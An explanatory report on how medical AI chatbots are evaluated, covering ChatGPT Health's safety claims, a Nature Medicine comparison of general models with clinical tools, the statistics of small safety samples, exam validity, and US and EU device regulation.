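In the same post, OpenAI reports that the share of health replies with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell how common flawed replies still are. If the rate fell from 10% to 2.9%, millions of the 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week would still get a flawed reply. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* also reports OpenAI's claim that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a harder test that OpenAI also uses to track its progress.

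OpenAI did evaluate its model with HealthBench, as it said at launch, but its claim of "support that people can trust" goes further than the evidence. A HealthBench average doesn't show how often the product fails in an emergency. When Mount Sinai's researchers tested this directly, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of about half of the emergencies.

### General models against specialised tools

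In June 2026, Nature Medicine published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues. It compares three general models with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of a reference work that many hospitals subscribe to. The journal released the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*, which shows how the evidence improved.

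The first version used only 500 questions from MedQA and 500 conversations from HealthBench. One reviewer called the HealthBench part circular because OpenAI had created the benchmark, its GPT-4.1 did all the grading, and its GPT-5 was among the top performers. The reviewer also pointed out that both tests were public and that the team had not checked for leaks. The team had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but sent them to the general models through programming interfaces, which may have different hidden instructions and length limits.

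In response, the team replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three models from different companies. More importantly, it collected 100 real questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT during their work. It also added Google's AI Overview as a sixth system. Twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer, which made 100 × 6 × 3 = 1,800 sets of ratings.

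| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Real questions (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The real questions were never public, and the general models still did better on them, which largely answers the objection about leaks. Using these questions also avoids the circular grading. The reviewer thought some circularity remained in the HealthBench scores, because the three general models being compared also made up the grading panel. The team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as its main evidence.

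All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89–95% of the scores were within a point of each other. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the rating of any one answer.

UpToDate's low average may owe a lot to refusals. It declined to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1–3% for the general models. If the raters gave each refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's actual answers averaged

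(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) ÷ 0.81 = 3.68

which is about level with Gemini. If refusals didn't count, its answers really were weaker. The physicians' optional notes on low-scoring answers, which leave out refusals, fit the more favourable reading. They mention 20 problems for UpToDate, 21 for GPT-5.2, 19 for Claude and 52 for OpenEvidence. A hospital might reasonably prefer a tool that declines one question in five, but it would need to know which questions.

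Timing also favoured the general models on the two public tests. The team queried the clinical tools between September and November 2025 but the general models in February 2026, and GPT-5.2 didn't exist until December. It put the real questions to all of them in February. Those questions may also have favoured the general models, because clinicians had chosen to put them to a GPT chatbot. Adam Rodman, a physician not involved in the study, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model.

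The team found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations, but the published test statistics are what one would get if the physicians had flagged only one or two of the 600 answers. That would be far too few to compare six systems, so the result is not evidence that they are equally safe. For the same reason, there is little evidence for the claim, which TechTarget quotes from the paper, that the clinical tools are "likely safe for routine use".

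OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Spichak reports that it accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their relevant interests under the journal's rules. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce it, since the team published only some of the 100 questions. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than general models, but the company helped design and run the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

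Independent evidence is also mixed. In the NOHARM benchmark, the clinical tools with retrieval had lower rates of potential severe harm than any of the general models, though one Nature Medicine reviewer called an earlier lead very narrow. NOHARM penalises missing a necessary test or treatment, while the NYU physicians also rated clarity, on which OpenEvidence scored worst. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but warned that the models also differed in age and size, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless.

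The paper's title claims an advantage "on Medical Benchmarks", and the evidence supports that claim for the versions tested. A hospital that wants to avoid missed treatments would learn more from NOHARM, and one that wants reliable drug doses should test the models on dosing.

### What 500 good answers rule out

Even if MedQA is a fair test, its 1,273 questions could cover at most 18% of the roughly 7,000 rare diseases. A random sample of that many questions about rare diseases would estimate a model's average accuracy on them to within about 3 percentage points. But MedQA's questions come from exams, and an average is a poor guide to a model's accuracy on the thirty diseases that a particular clinic treats. Showing that a model's error rate on one disease is below 5% takes about 60 questions answered without a mistake, or 420,000 questions for all 7,000 diseases.

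Claims of safety are subject to the same limit as claims about missed diagnoses. If an evaluator finds no harmful error in n answers, the true rate p could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing none, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about 5%. With 500 answers, p could still be 0.6%, which would mean six harmful answers a day at a hospital whose staff ask 1,000 questions a day. The true rate may be far lower, but to show that it is below one in 10,000, the evaluator needs 30,000 answers without a harmful error.

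This calculation assumes that graders notice every harmful answer. If they notice only a share s, the limit rises to

p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × s)

so graders who miss half of the harmful answers raise it from 0.6% to 1.2%. Omissions are especially easy to miss. The 500 questions also have to resemble the ones that people will ask. If only 2% of them concern rare diseases, the test contains ten such answers, and ten without an error still allow an error rate of 26% on rare diseases.

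### Whether an exam measures clinical ability

A large test with fresh questions can still have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Here the ability is safe clinical work, and the test is often an exam. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that an overall exam score can't explain how a model fails or predict how it will do on a task outside the exam. They cite a study in which GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exams, although language models sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose, which a percentage score counts the same as any other wrong answer.

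In two related papers from 2025, Raji and colleagues criticise the reliance on medical exams as benchmarks, and Alaa and colleagues propose testing a benchmark's construct validity by comparing its results with real clinical data. The trial with members of the UK public was a test of this kind, and MedQA scores did not predict how well people did with each model's help.

Exams certify doctors too, but nobody practises after passing only a written exam. As Sun and colleagues point out, UK medical students also take a practical assessment. The US dropped its practical licensing exam in 2021, but graduates there still train for years under supervision. A written exam also works better for people because a medical student with a high score has usually examined patients and seen what happens to them. A model can get the same score without having done either, so its score isn't evidence of that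 experience.

Benchmark scores track real improvements. In the Nature Medicine study, the five systems finished in the same order on MedQA as on the clinicians' real questions, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Between GPT-4o and o3, scores rose from 32.0% to 59.8% on HealthBench and from 49.3% to 78.6% on Microsoft's diagnostic cases. A much higher score on a medical benchmark is therefore a fair reason to expect a better model. It's a poor guide to performance on rare diseases, though, where GPT-5.4 on its own scored no higher than the much older o1-preview had on a similar set of cases.

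Others reply that the alternative to a model may be no care at all. Nori and colleagues see possible gains for clinicians in remote and under-resourced settings, and in NOHARM even the worst model had less potential for severe harm than a doctor who did nothing. Where people have no other source of help, a model with known faults may well be worth using. But few people are in that position, and in the UK trial, those who used a search engine or their usual websites named relevant conditions more often than those who used a model. A claim about access should therefore compare the model with whatever its intended users would otherwise do. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there isn't yet enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve patients' outcomes.

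### What regulators ask for

The maker's stated purpose for a product largely determines what evidence regulators require. This gives the phrase "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" legal weight, because software that only informs people about their health may not count as a medical device. (When it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, OpenAI left out users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.)

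In the US, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules. The software must be for health professionals rather than patients, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A reference tool that cites its sources may qualify, and its maker then doesn't have to show the Food and Drug Administration any evidence of accuracy.

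If the software counts as a device, its maker usually has to show either that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, which often takes no new clinical trial, or that there is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices describe their training data and keep their test data separate from it. A company that builds on a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra can be confident that the two are separate only if it tests on new or private cases.

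The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no matching exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The maker also has to provide a clinical evaluation. Under EU guidance from 2020, the maker should have evidence that the software's output has an accepted link to the patient's condition, that the software produces this output accurately, and that the output is useful for the intended patients. An exam score would provide only part of this evidence.

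Neither the FDA nor EU law sets a pass mark on MedQA or HealthBench. A hospital should ask the vendor for the product's stated purpose and the clinical evidence behind it. That evidence doesn't cover other uses, such as diagnosing ultra-rare diseases with a tool meant for looking up guidelines, so the hospital will have to test any other use it plans.
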